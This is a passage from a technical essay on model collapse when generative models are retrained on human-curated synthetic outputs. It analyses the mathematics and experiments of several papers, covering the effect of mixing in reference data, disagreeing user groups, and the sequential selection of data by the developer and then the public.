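M is the average of exp(r) under p∞ itself. Only one value of M makes p∞ sum to one, because the sum falls as M rises.

Expanding the fraction as a geometric series shows that the limit is made up of layers, one for each past round. The newest layer is the latest reference data, before any selection. The next is what remains of the previous round's reference data after one selection, the third is what remains of the data from the round before that after two, and so on. In the two-output example, the liked output makes up 10 percent of the newest layer, then 23, 45 and 69 percent of the next three. A small α gives more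 weight to the old, heavily selected layers.

For the two outputs, the formula reduces to a quadratic equation in the liked output's share. At α = 0.5 and large K, M is 1.59 and this share is 0.1 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 2.72/1.59), or about 34 percent. The table gives the share for several mixtures. The finite-pool values are computed directly from the update.

| Reference share α | K = 2 | K = 4 | very large K |
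|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 25.1% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

With 90 percent real data, the users' preference barely affects what the model produces. With 10 percent real data, an output that appears in one in ten real examples makes up most of what the model produces, whatever the pool size. Pool size matters most at α = 0.5, where going from pairs to very large pools doubles that output's share.

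Adding reference data in every round limits how far selection builds up. At large K, the loop without reference data passes a share of 34 percent after about 1.6 rounds, 86 percent after 4 and 98.6 percent after 6.4. The loops that mix in reference data stay at these shares permanently.

With more than two outputs, the mixed loop converges to a distribution that the unmixed loop never produces. Take the earlier three outputs A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. One round of pure selection with a large pool gives 18, 29 and 53 percent. The mixed loop with α = 0.5 ends at 28, 21 and 51 percent. C is about equally common in both, but the mixed loop keeps more of A, the least-liked output, and less of B. RLHF would multiply the odds between any two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so no value of β gives this limit. Because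 the limit depends so directly on p_ref, Wei and colleagues ask how to choose reference data that preserves desired attributes.

To prove that the loop reaches this limit, Zhao and colleagues need a different measure of distance. The total variation distance to the limit might grow in some rounds. They use the Hilbert projective metric, which compares the largest and smallest ratios of two distributions:

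d_H(p, q) = log [ max p(x)/q(x) ] − log [ min p(x)/q(x) ].

Multiplying p by a constant leaves this distance unchanged. At large K, the update applies a linear operation with positive coefficients, then divides by Mₜ, the current average of exp(r). The division doesn't change the distance, and Birkhoff proved that positive linear operations never increase it. Zhao and colleagues show that the distance goes to zero. In the two-output example with α = 0.5, starting from the reference, it falls from 1.55 to 0.97, 0.59 and 0.34 in three rounds.

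The result is also stronger because it uses the Hilbert metric rather than total variation. Total variation can be tiny even when a rare output has vanished, because that output contributes little to the sum. A Hilbert distance near zero means that every output, however rare, has a probability close to its limit in relative terms. The proof requires rewards that are bounded above and below, a first model that contains nothing too rare in the reference data, and a condition on α, which can fail.

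### What happens when reference data are too scarce at the top

Let u(x) = exp(r(x))/exp(r*) be the utility of an output relative to the best one, so that u runs from 0 to 1. Let S be the average of 1/(1 − u) over the reference data. Zhao and colleagues require αS > 1. If the best outputs have positive probability in the reference data, as they do whenever the number of outputs is finite, S is infinite and any α above zero satisfies the condition. The condition matters when outputs in the reference data become rarer as their utility approaches a maximum that none of them reaches.

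The answer for that case comes from population genetics. At large K, the distribution of utility in the loop follows

Pₜ₊₁(du) = (1 − α) · u · Pₜ(du) / (mean of u) + α · Q(du),

where Q is the distribution of u in the reference data. This is the equation that Kingman (1978), in *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation*, used for the fitness of a very large population. There, u is fitness, α is the probability of a mutation, and Q is the distribution of fitness among mutants. Most models treat a mutation as a small change to the parent's fitness. In Kingman's model, the mutant's fitness has nothing to do with the parent's, as if the mutation had knocked over a house of cards. Reference data act in the same way, because they replace part of the selected material with fresh draws that no user has selected. Zhao and colleagues do not cite Kingman, but the two models have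 the same form.

Yuan (2020) states Kingman's theorem in full in *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities*. If αS ≥ 1, the population converges in total variation to the limit that Zhao and colleagues found. If αS < 1, it converges in a weaker sense, to a limit with two parts. The reference distribution multiplied by α/(1 − u) makes up a share αS of the total, and a lump at the maximum, u = 1, makes up the remaining 1 − αS. The lump represents outputs that get ever closer to the maximum without reaching it. Physicists compare this to Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a fraction of the particles in a cold gas occupies the lowest energy state.

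For example, suppose the reference density of u is 2(1 − u). Then S = 2, and a lump forms whenever α is below one half. Its size is 1 − 2α, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over all values of u. With α = 0.1, the lump contains 80 percent of the model's output, even though only one output in 10,000 in the reference data has a utility above 0.99.

Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, describe the lump forming as a gamma-shaped wave whose distance from the maximum in round n is of the order of 1/n. In the example the average distance is about 2/n, so after 100 rounds the typical output in the wave is about 2 percent below the best possible utility. *Emergence of condensation* assumes that the first population has fewer near-optimal members than the mutants, but a first model equal to the reference produces a wave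 of the same shape.

By Kingman's theorem, mixing in real data guarantees that part of the model's output stays varied, but the rest can still collapse. This may be the normal case for images. Suppose the reward has a single smooth peak and the reference density is finite there. Outputs whose utility is within a small h of the maximum then fill a ball with radius proportional to √h, so in d dimensions their reference probability is proportional to h^(d/2). S is therefore infinite for d = 1 or 2 and finite for d ≥ 3. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If nearly all real images have utility far below the maximum, S is barely above 1, and the lump makes up almost the entire synthetic share.

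In practice the lump could take a very long time to appear, because outputs near a peak in thousands of dimensions are extremely rare. With K = 4 and α = 0.5, a group of outputs can at most double its probability per round, so one that starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ needs more than 300 rounds to reach a noticeable probability. If the pool is finite and α is above (K − 1)/K, the cap on pₜ(x)/p_ref(x) prevents a lump from forming.

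Kingman's model also covers the case where the first model can produce an output better than anything in the reference data, which Zhao and colleagues exclude at large K. If all reference outputs have the same reward and the better output's reward is δ higher, the better output survives only if (1 − α) · exp(δ) > 1, where α is the share of reference data in each round. For δ = 1, the reference share must be below 63 percent. If α is 0.1, the better output eventually makes up 84 percent of the model's outputs, almost the same as the 86 percent it would reach if it also made up a tenth of the reference data.

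Yuan extends the theorem to shares of reference data (α) that vary at random from round to round. For the new output to survive in the case just described, the average of log(1 − α) must exceed −δ. The output survives with a constant share of 60 percent. If each round has either 30 or 90 percent reference data with equal chance, the average share is still 60 percent, but the output dies out because a single round at 90 percent undoes several rounds of growth.

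If utility has no maximum, reference data do not stop the drift. *The shape of the emerging condensate in effective models of condensation* (2017) cites work by Park and Krug on this version of Kingman's model, in which the condensate forms at infinity.

### How much small changes in reward matter

A measured or assumed reward is never exactly right, and without reference data, a small error in it can completely change the outcome. Suppose two outputs are equally common at the start and have rewards 0.01 and 0. The unmixed loop ends with only the first. If the rewards are swapped, it ends with only the second, and the total variation distance between the two limits is 1, the largest possible value. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that whenever some outputs have rewards just below the maximum, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can replace the limit with one that has no outputs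 in common with it.

When outputs are this close to tied, they separate so slowly that a developer would hardly notice which is ahead after retraining ten times. The instability affects where the loop would eventually end up, and gives little reason to worry about an abrupt change in the next model.

With reference data, the same pair hardly moves. At α = 0.1 and large K, the favoured output settles at 52.2 percent, and swapping the rewards brings it to 47.8. For finite pools above the contraction threshold, Zhao and colleagues give an explicit guarantee. If no reward changes by more than η, the two runs never differ by more than

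η · ρ / (4(1 − ρ))

in total variation, however long they continue, where ρ = (1 − α)K as before. A change of η in the rewards alters H(x) by at most Kη/2, which shifts the model by at most ρη/4 in one round. Later rounds shrink earlier errors by the factor ρ while adding new ones of the same size, and the sum of this series is the bound. For K = 4 and α = 0.8 the limit is η itself, so an error of 0.1 in the rewards moves at most 10 percent of the probability. At α = 0.9 it moves less than 2 percent. As α approaches 0.75, the bound grows without limit. For very large pools they prove only that the difference goes to zero along with the change in rewards, under a slightly stricter version of the condition on α.

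Zhao and colleagues call the combination of a raised reward and this kind of stability "superalignment". The term overstates what the theorems prove, which is that the average of exp(r) rises above its starting value and that small errors in r have small effects. If users systematically choose attractive but false answers, a loop can satisfy both conditions while becoming less truthful. The paper's practical conclusion, that reference data are essential for robustness, is well supported within the model.

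### The experiments with real data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated three of their experiments with real data added. For the eight clusters and the two moons, they used equal amounts of real and selected points, with each selected point chosen from a pair. In these runs λ and 1/(K − 1) both equal 1, whereas the theorems require λ to be strictly less than 1/(K − 1). The model still remained stable, keeping all the regions of the data and producing more points where the reward was high.

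The CIFAR-10 run used λ = 1/2, so two thirds of each training set was real photographs. The reward was again the classifier's confidence, which had skewed the class proportions in the run without real data. With real images added, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size. The average reward rose, then levelled off. The measured distance from real images changed much less than in the runs without real data, and precision still went up.

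Ferbach and colleagues do not give the pool size K for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the run met the condition of Theorem 2.4, λ < 1/(K − 1). With λ = 1/2, the condition holds only for pairs. The team kept one generated image in twenty. If each was the winner of its own pool of twenty, the theorem would require more than 95 percent real data, and the run had 67 percent. The team may instead have used pairs, if it used only some of the generated images or discarded most of the winners. The experiment therefore fits the theory in general but cannot confirm the bound on the KL divergence.

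The explicit limit explains the result better. In the earlier example, the rewards of two classes differ by 0.3, which shifts their odds about 400-fold in twenty rounds without real data. If the two classes are equally common in the real data, and real data makes up two thirds of the training set, the formula gives the favoured class a final share of 53.7 percent of their combined total. This is hard to distinguish from an even split in a plot of class proportions. The team tested only this mixture on photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how little real data would have been enough.

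CIFAR-10 also has thousands of real examples of every class, an advantage that an image service lacks. The theory applies to each prompt separately, so the relevant reference share is the one for that prompt. Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the selection of Midjourney images with the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom", for which there are presumably no real photographs. A training set may be two thirds real overall and still have α close to zero for such prompts, unless the network generalizes enough from related real images.

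## Users who disagree with one another

Real data are scarce for many of the prompts people try, but disagreement among users might also keep outputs varied, because people who want different things keep different outputs. Two models of disagreement give opposite results. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the loop still collapses onto the outputs with the highest average appeal. Falahati and colleagues, in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that two groups of users can each keep a lasting share of the output without any real data. The first model averages users' tastes before outputs are selected, while the second has each group select outputs separately and then pools the selections.

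### Noise on each candidate

In Zhao and colleagues' model, a candidate's appeal is its reward r(x) plus the random term ε(x), and every candidate in a pool gets its own independent draw of ε. In a very large pool the draws average out. The update keeps its old form, except that exp(r(x)) becomes

Q(x) = exp(r(x)) · E[exp(ε(x))].

The loop behaves as if everyone had the reward log Q(x), and it collapses onto the outputs with the highest Q.

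If the noise has the same distribution for every output, Q is a multiple of exp(r), and the limit is the same as without disagreement. This changes when some outputs are more divisive than others. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ multiplies Q by exp(σ²/2), so an output with an average reward of 0.6 and σ = 1 has Q = 3.00, while an output to which everyone gives exactly 1.0 has Q = 2.72. The divisive output takes over, although people like it less on average, because the exponential raises the weight more for rewards above the output's average than it lowers it for rewards below. A reward one unit above average multiplies the weight by 2.72, a reward one unit below multiplies it by 0.37, and the mean of these two factors is 1.54.

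The divisive output's advantage depends on large pools. In a pair, it beats the other output only 42 percent of the time. With four candidates, a rare divisive output loses about 11 percent of its share per round, and it can gain share only in pools of 14 or more. However strongly someone prefers a candidate, it can win only the pool it is in. Zhao and colleagues prove collapse in finite pools only for noise that is alike for all outputs, and they list uneven noise as an open problem.

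Independent noise also gives two identical pictures in the same pool different random terms, as if a different person had judged each one. That may fit a website where strangers rate posts one at a time, but it fits a Midjourney user poorly, because one person's tastes apply to all four pictures.

### Each group makes its own choices

Falahati and colleagues keep the tastes of one chooser together. Their model has two reward functions, r₁ and r₂. For each pool, group 1 makes the choice with probability q and group 2 with probability 1 − q, in both cases by the Luce rule. If H₁ and H₂ are the curation weights under the two rewards, then

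pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [ q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x) ].

For very large pools this becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [ q · exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x))/Z₂ ],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) under the current model.

The separate denominators protect each group's influence on the model. Group 1 supplies a share q of the training data in every round, whatever the model produces. If the model drifts toward group 2's favourites, it produces fewer outputs that group 1 likes, and Z₁ falls. Group 1 then concentrates its choices on the few outputs it still likes, which raises their weight in the training data.

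In the noise model, both groups share one denominator. Suppose each candidate's judge comes from group 1 with probability q. Then Q(x) = q · exp(r₁(x)) + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x)), and a group that finds little to like loses influence over the next model. Strong feelings also count for more. If a fifth of people give an output a reward of 3 and the rest give it 0, its Q is 4.8. An output that everyone gives 1.5 has a Q of only 4.5, so the divisive output takes over completely. When the groups choose separately, it settles at about 3 percent.

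Population geneticists draw the same distinction. *Sympatric ecological divergence with coevolution of niche preference* adapts Levene's model, in which selection acts separately in two habitats and each habitat then contributes offspring in proportion to its size. Geneticists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, a habitat where few individuals survive contributes less. Theory predicts that hard selection preserves less variety, but according to *Killing them softly*, experiments have yet to show this clearly. In one of the few tests, mixed strains of algae kept substantial variety over 50 generations no matter how the experimenter regulated their numbers.

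### How large a minority must be

Take two outputs, A and B, and very large pools. Group 1 gives A a reward of Δ and B a reward of 0, and group 2 does the reverse. Let a be A's share of the model's output. Both outputs can persist only if their weights are equal, which requires q/Z₁ = (1 − q)/Z₂. Here Z₁ = 1 + a(e^Δ − 1) and Z₂ = e^Δ − a(e^Δ − 1), so

a = (q · e^Δ − (1 − q)) / (e^Δ − 1).

This is positive only if q > 1/(1 + e^Δ). A smaller group loses its output altogether.

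| Minority's share of choices | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 29.7% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

A minority always ends up with less than its share of choices. The shortfall is (1 − 2q)/(e^Δ − 1). It is large when preferences are weak, because members of each group then often pick the other group's favourite, and the majority makes more of the choices.

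Small pools are much harsher. When A is rare, a pool holds it at most once, so even if group 1 picks it every time and group 2 never does, its share grows by a factor of at most K · q per round. In a pool of K candidates, a minority's output therefore needs q > 1/K to survive, and its taste must also be strong enough that

e^Δ > (K(1 − q) − 1) / (Kq − 1).

When users choose between two outputs, the first condition requires a majority, so only the larger group's favourite survives, however strong the tastes are. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, a group that makes 25 percent or less of the choices loses its favourite at any Δ. A group that makes 30 percent needs Δ above 2.2 to keep its favourite, compared with 0.85 in very large pools. With ten candidates, a 20 percent group needs Δ above 1.95.

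Falahati and colleagues discuss small pools only as an approximation to large ones. Their bound on the error shrinks like √(log K / K), where K is the pool size, so it is weak at K = 4. In the services that motivate the theory, pool size may determine whether a minority's output survives.

Standard RLHF underrepresents minority preferences even more. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that it vastly overrepresents the majority preference. If a fraction q of people prefer A to B and a single reward model is fitted to their comparisons, A's reward minus B's is log(q/(1 − q)). If 20 percent prefer A, the odds of A over B are 1 to 4 among these people. When the model starts out equally likely to produce either output, RLHF with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 makes its odds of producing A over B 1 to 4¹⁰, about one in a million.

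### The general bounds

Falahati and colleagues prove their results for regions of outputs instead of single ones. Group i's region contains every output whose reward is within ε of the highest value of rᵢ. The two regions must not overlap, and the first model must produce outputs in both. The proof also needs a gap: in group 2's region, r₁ must be at least Δ₁ − ε below its maximum, and in group 1's region, r₂ must be at least Δ₂ − ε below its own. The leakage factors

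κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)) and κ₂ = exp(−(Δ₂ − 2ε))

then limit how strongly each group's choices can favour the other group's region relative to its own.

Once the probability outside both regions has disappeared, group 1's choices land in its own region with probability at least a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)). A share that has settled must therefore satisfy a ≥ q · a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)). Solving this for a, and doing the same for group 2, gives

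(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂).

As the reward gap between the regions grows, both bounds approach q. If q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, the share eventually stays between the bounds even if it never converges, so neither region can vanish.

In the two-output example, κ is e^(−Δ). For a 20 percent minority at Δ = 2, the bounds are 7.5 and 23.1 percent, and the true value is 10.6 percent. The theorem's guarantee of survival is valid but cautious, since at Δ = 1 it covers only groups above 37 percent, although 27 percent is enough.

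The same argument works for M groups with shares q₁, …, q_M, and each region's limiting share again approaches its group's share of choices as leakage vanishes. If each group prefers one output by Δ and is indifferent among the rest, a group survives when its share exceeds 1/(e^Δ + M − 1), provided the other groups survive too. At Δ = 2, this threshold is 12 percent for two groups and 9 percent for five.

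### What the loop maximises

Falahati and colleagues do not prove that the shares always settle. For a finite number of outputs, an older result does. The large-pool update is identical to an algorithm that Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, trace to work by Shepp and Vardi and by Cover. Engineers use it to reconstruct medical scans and investors to divide money among stocks. It maximises

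F(p) = q · log E_p[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) · log E_p[exp(r₂)].

The bracket in the update is the derivative of F with respect to the probability of x, so each round multiplies an output's probability by the rate at which F rises with that probability. *Convergence Rate Analysis of the Multiplicative Gradient Method for PET-Type Problems* (Renbo Zhao, 2021) proves that F never falls, that the model converges to a single limit, and that after t rounds F is within KL(p*‖p₀)/(t + 1) of its maximum, where p* is any distribution that maximises F. The proof assumes that the first model can produce every output, but it does not require separate regions.

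When all users shared one preference, every round raised the average of exp(r), but with two preferences only the weighted combination F is sure to rise, and a group can end up worse off than it began. For example, with Δ = 2, q = 0.2, and A and B starting at one half each, the minority's average of exp(r₁) falls from 4.2 to 1.7.

Chu and Li also connect the algorithm to markets in which buyers set the prices of goods by dividing fixed budgets among them. In the loop, a group's budget is its share of choices. The group can spend this share on different outputs but cannot lose it.

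Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit as a bargain. In Nash's theory of bargaining, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one, with each gain raised to an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power. If a mixture gives group 1's region a share a, and each group would get the other's region without an agreement, their gains are proportional to a and 1 − a. The weighted product a^q · (1 − a)^(1 − q) is highest at a = q.

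This bargaining solution is calculated independently of the loop, which reaches the same point only when leakage vanishes. For the 20 percent minority at Δ = 2, the bargaining solution gives 20 percent and the loop gives 10.6 percent. But at any leakage, the loop exactly solves a different Nash problem, because maximising F is the same as maximising E[exp(r₁)]^q · E[exp(r₂)]^(1 − q). In this problem, exp(r) measures each group's benefit, and zero is its value without agreement. This version is less generous to minorities because it counts even a disliked output as a gain. Whether either bargain is fair depends on whether a group's share of choices fairly measures its claim.

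The function F also determines how much variety survives. Each output that remains in the limit must have a weight of exactly 1. For two groups, the pairs (exp(r₁(x)), exp(r₂(x))) of all surviving outputs must therefore lie on one straight line. Unless some outputs tie or line up by coincidence, a line passes through at most two of them. More generally, M groups preserve at most M outputs for each prompt. More outputs survive when there are exact ties, as with a single preference, and Falahati and colleagues prove this for regions where both rewards are constant. With two groups and no such ties, a model that could once draw thousands of different dogs still collapses, but onto two dogs rather than a single favourite.

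Users with very many different tastes can preserve more variety in the outputs. Suppose outputs are numbers, a user whose ideal is u gives x the reward −(x − u)²/2, and the ideals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the first model is normal with the same mean, the large-pool loop converges to a normal distribution with variance s² − 1 when s is above 1, and to a single point otherwise. With s = 2, the model's standard deviation converges to 1.73, even with no real data. The outcome depends on how far users' ideals differ relative to how readily each user accepts something else. If the same users judged candidates independently, as in the noise model, the loop would collapse to the centre for every s.

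Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that preferences varied substantially among 15,000 people in five countries. Real crowds therefore probably contain many more than two tastes, but this finding does not show whether preferences on a given prompt vary enough to prevent collapse.

### Compromises and changing groups

The two-region theorem assumes that outputs outside the regions lose probability in every round, by at least a constant factor. This assumption fails if there is a good compromise, a third output C to which both groups give the reward R. When the groups are equal in size and the pools are very large, C's probability goes to 1 if e^R > (e^Δ + 1)/2 and to 0 if e^R is smaller. At Δ = 2, C wins when R is above 1.43. With pairs, the threshold is lower, at R = Δ/2, which is 1 when Δ = 2.

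Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this case and argue that the compromise should count as a further region. This is mathematically reasonable, but it weakens the claim that disagreement prevents collapse, because two groups with strong and opposite tastes can still converge on one output. More groups make this more likely. With M equal groups and strong tastes, a compromise wins if its reward is within about log M of the reward of each group's favourite, a margin of 0.7 for two groups and 1.6 for five.

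Whether the assumption holds also depends on how wide the regions are. In the paper's main artificial example, outputs are points in the plane, the rewards are minus the squared distances from (2, 2) and (8, 8), and the first model is a broad normal distribution between them. With ε = 0.1, the assumption fails because a point at distance 0.5 from (2, 2) or (8, 8) lies outside the regions, yet the first round multiplies its probability by about 36. With ε = 5, the assumption holds throughout. The theorem therefore applies only when the regions are wide, and it does not rule out the model shrinking to a point inside each.

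The theory treats q as a fixed share of choices, not people, so a few heavy users can outweigh many occasional ones. If members of a minority leave because the model serves them poorly, q falls, and at Δ = 2 a group that drops below 12 percent of choices loses its output. A developer could prevent this by sampling choices from each group at a set rate, and Falahati and colleagues say q may represent such a policy. Wei and colleagues describe a version in which each group's tastes also respond to the model, but leave open whether the groups would converge or stay apart.

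### The experiments

Falahati and colleagues tested the theory with formulas, classifiers and trained scoring models instead of people. The results matched the theory most closely when they repeated the large-pool update for 50 rounds. At q = 0.1 and a distance of 2 between the regions, group 1's region ended with 9.0 percent of the probability, between bounds of 8.2 and 10.2 percent. At q = 0.9 it ended with 91.0 percent. Both shares differ slightly from q in the majority's favour, as the formula predicts. Across values of q, the typical gap between the final share and q was about 13 percentage points at distance 1 and 0.7 at distance 2.

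These runs check the algebra but provide no evidence about real networks, and the reporting has errors. One row is labelled q = 0.2, but its lower bound of 0.235 fits the value of 0.25 given in the text. In the text, outside probability also disappears about ten times as fast at distance 8 as at distance 2, but the table lists nearly equal rates.

For the example in the plane, the team ran 50 rounds. In each, they generated 100 candidates, made 500 selections from them, and fitted a new model to the selected candidates. With q = 0.5, the model still covered both regions, and the variance of both rewards stayed positive. With one reward, the model shrank into one region. In runs with q from 0.1 to 0.9, the weights of the two clusters closely followed q. But the team had built the predicted number of clusters into the model by fitting a single normal distribution in the first nine rounds and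 a mixture of exactly two from the tenth.

The experiment tested the role of compromise by moving the two centres closer together. At distances of 4 and 6, the model kept two clusters. Near a distance of 2, the variance dropped sharply and the clusters merged into a compromise. For these rewards and very large pools, the theoretical update gives a transition at √2 (about 1.4), which roughly agrees with the experiment.

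On CIFAR-10, the team followed the design of Ferbach and colleagues' airplane experiment for 25 rounds, but rewarded up to five classes. The reward for each class was a constant γ times the classifier's probability for that class. The table gives the entropy of the class proportions (0 for a single class, 2.30 for ten equally common classes) and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from real images (lower is better).

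| Rewards used | Class entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.032 | 100.0 |
| two, q = 0.1 | 0.010 | 90.1 |
| two, q = 0.2 | 0.113 | 85.3 |
| two, q = 0.3 | 0.036 | 83.2 |
| two, q = 0.4 | 0.791 | 80.2 |
| two, q = 0.5 | 1.098 | 77.6 |
| three, equal | 1.357 | 64.2 |
| four, equal | 1.670 | 44.5 |
| five, equal | 1.687 | 35.9 |

Equal groups of users clearly preserved more variety than a single group. Part of the improvement in FID is expected, because rewarding five classes keeps the model generating half of the dataset's classes. With two equal groups, the entropy was above 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so other classes had not yet disappeared.

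The results for unequal groups contradict the prediction that shares settle near q. A 30/70 split would have an entropy of 0.61, but the measured 0.036 corresponds to a minority share of about 0.6 percent if only two classes remain. If the pools held twenty images, as keeping one image in twenty suggests, and γ was 5, as in the airplane experiment, the minority should have kept close to 30 percent. Pools of three could explain the result, since 30 percent is below one third and 40 percent is above it. A small γ or errors in training could also explain it. The paper gives neither K nor γ for these runs. Its separate test of pool size, in which the curves were nearly identical from K = 256 upward, started at K = 16, so it didn't cover the small pools in which minorities are most at risk.

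Another CIFAR-10 experiment replaced the class rewards with three image-scoring models: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. FID rose to between 60 and 72 with one scorer, settled between 52 and 58 with two, and stayed near 44 with all three. When the aesthetic predictor was left out, the variance of its scores fell about as much as it did with a single scorer. The result is more relevant to practice than the one with class rewards because these scorers disagree in a less artificial way. It also shows that variety survives mainly along the dimensions that at least one selector judges.

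The first text experiment used a small GPT-2-style language model and two preferred text lengths. In each of 20 rounds, the team selected 200 texts, trained the model on them, generated 200 more, and added those that passed selection to the pool. The lengths stayed more varied when the two preferred lengths were further apart. This is weak evidence for the theorem because the pool started with 1,000 sequences of real text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Also, if the loop had settled on two equally common lengths, the entropy of the lengths would be one bit regardless of the distance between them.

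The last experiment comes closest to how developers train chatbots. The team retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds on selected answers, with 500 new answers per round. One scorer rewarded helpfulness and another rewarded safety. Selecting for one reduced the other, while alternating between them kept both competitive. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of varied wording, was about 0.60 with both scorers and 0.47 to 0.49 with one. Perplexity on held-out text, which measures how poorly the model predicts that text, rose by about 6 with both scorers and by 8 or 9 with one. Alternating therefore slowed the model's decline but did not stop it. An answer can also be both helpful and safe, so the model may have found compromises rather than kept two separate kinds of answer.

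In the paper's plain-language summary, Falahati and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on how people select synthetic data and is not an inevitable result of using it. The theory supports this for collapse onto one favourite, if pools are large, groups are big enough and no compromise satisfies everyone. The experiments support only the weaker claim that selecting by several balanced criteria preserves more variety than selecting by one. Neither the theory nor the experiments show that disagreement can replace real data. Real data preserve some share of every output they contain, even those nobody likes, while disagreement protects only outputs that a large enough group favours. Falahati and colleagues announce comparisons with other methods in the appendix but include none, so they leave untested how disagreement and real data compare in practice.

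## The developer selects first and the public second

Groups with different tastes can each keep a share of the output when every group chooses from the model's full range. But users of a commercial model can choose only from what it produces after its developer has filtered the training data. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues treat these two selections as a repeated game in which the developer decides which outputs the model learns from, and the public then decides which of the released model's outputs to share and keep.

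In each round, the developer selects part of a dataset by the Luce choice rule with reward r_O, and the next model trains on that part. The public then selects from the new model's outputs with its own reward r_P. The selected outputs join the dataset, and the developer selects from this larger dataset in the next round.

### Three outcomes

The developer and the public each have favourites, the outputs they reward most highly, and the outcome depends on how much these overlap. If both have the same favourites, the model collapses onto them, and the probability of all other outputs falls exponentially. The same collapse happens under a single preference, but here each round has two selections.

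If the developer and the public share some favourite outputs but not others, only the shared favourites remain in the long run. Suppose the developer likes A and B equally, and the public likes B and C equally. A becomes less likely whenever the public selects, and C becomes less likely whenever the developer selects, while B becomes more likely each time. With a reward gap of 1, very large pools and a starting probability of one third each, B's probability rises to 58, 79 and 91 percent over three rounds. Falahati and colleagues call such an outcome a "lowest common denominator" and count it as a failure. The loss of variety supports that judgment, but both the developer and the public like B at least as much as the outputs that disappear.

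If the owner and the public have disjoint favourites, the owner's favourites survive and the public chooses among them, a result the paper calls asymmetric refinement. Suppose the owner gives its highest reward to both A and a variant A′, and the public slightly prefers A′ to A. The loop then ends at A′, even if the public would much rather have B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis that covers the same game, concludes that the order in which preferences are applied plays a critical role.

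*The Alignment Game* also proves that neither side can improve its long-run outcome by selecting as if it had different preferences, whatever the other side does. If so, the owner's advantage comes entirely from selecting first.

### A compromise can beat the owner's favourite

The result for disjoint favourites depends on how the two selections combine. Suppose each side selects once per round, from very large pools. The owner's selection multiplies the probability of x in proportion to exp(r_O(x)), and the public's in proportion to exp(r_P(x)). A full round gives

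pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x)) / Mₜ,

where Mₜ is the average of exp(r_O + r_P) under pₜ. This is the exponential tilt for a single selector whose reward is the sum of the two, so the loop ends at the outputs with the highest sum. Shared favourites always have the highest sum, because they give both sides their maximum at once. The formula therefore confirms the results for identical and overlapping favourites, but it can contradict the one for disjoint favourites.

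Suppose output A has a reward of 2 for the owner and 0 for the public, B has the reverse, and C is a compromise with a reward of 1.5 for each. The total reward is 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. If each output starts with a probability of one third, the probabilities of A and C change as follows.

| Round | A after the owner selects | C after the owner selects | A after the public selects | C after the public selects |
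|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 21% | 58% |
| 2 | 36% | 59% | 11% | 79% |
| 3 | 18% | 80% | 5% | 91% |

The owner's first selection puts A ahead, but the public's selection reverses this, and C leads from the second round on. The loop ends at C, which is neither side's favourite.

Several other ways of passing on the data give nearly the same result. In the game, the public's picks join a growing dataset, so each batch is a smaller part of it than the last. This slows the loop without changing its direction. Late in the process, an output whose sum is 1 below the best loses half its share each time the dataset triples in size. If the developer's selections also entered the dataset, in equal number with the public's, A would keep about 2 percent and C would have the rest. C also gains on A when the pools are small. If both sides choose from pairs and almost every output is A, C's share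 grows by 23 percent per round.

A wins only if the developer's selection is much stronger than the public's. If the developer filters and retrains n times for every selection by the public, the loop moves toward the highest value of n · r_O + r_P. This is 2n for A and 1.5n + 1.5 for C, so A wins once n exceeds 3. A also wins if the developer chooses more sharply, as though its rewards were more than three times as large. A hard filter is the strongest form of selection. If the developer deletes everything except its own favourites, the public can only choose among those, as the paper describes.

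The honesty theorem also fits this kind of priority better than it fits simple multiplication. If the two rewards add up, the owner gains by exaggerating. When it selects as if its rewards were four times as large, A's sum rises to 8 and C's to 7.5, so A wins and the owner gets an output worth 2 to it instead of 1.5. If the owner's ranking has absolute priority, it gains nothing by exaggerating, because its favourites win anyway.

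Both theorems would therefore hold in a loop where the owner's selection is a hard filter, or finishes before the public's preferences have any effect. A single selection by the Luce rule with bounded rewards meets neither condition, since it changes the odds between two outputs only by a limited factor. It is unclear which form of priority the theorem for disjoint favourites relies on. The claim that the owner sets the range is convincing for developers who apply hard filters, but not for those who only favour some outputs over others.

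### When the order itself matters

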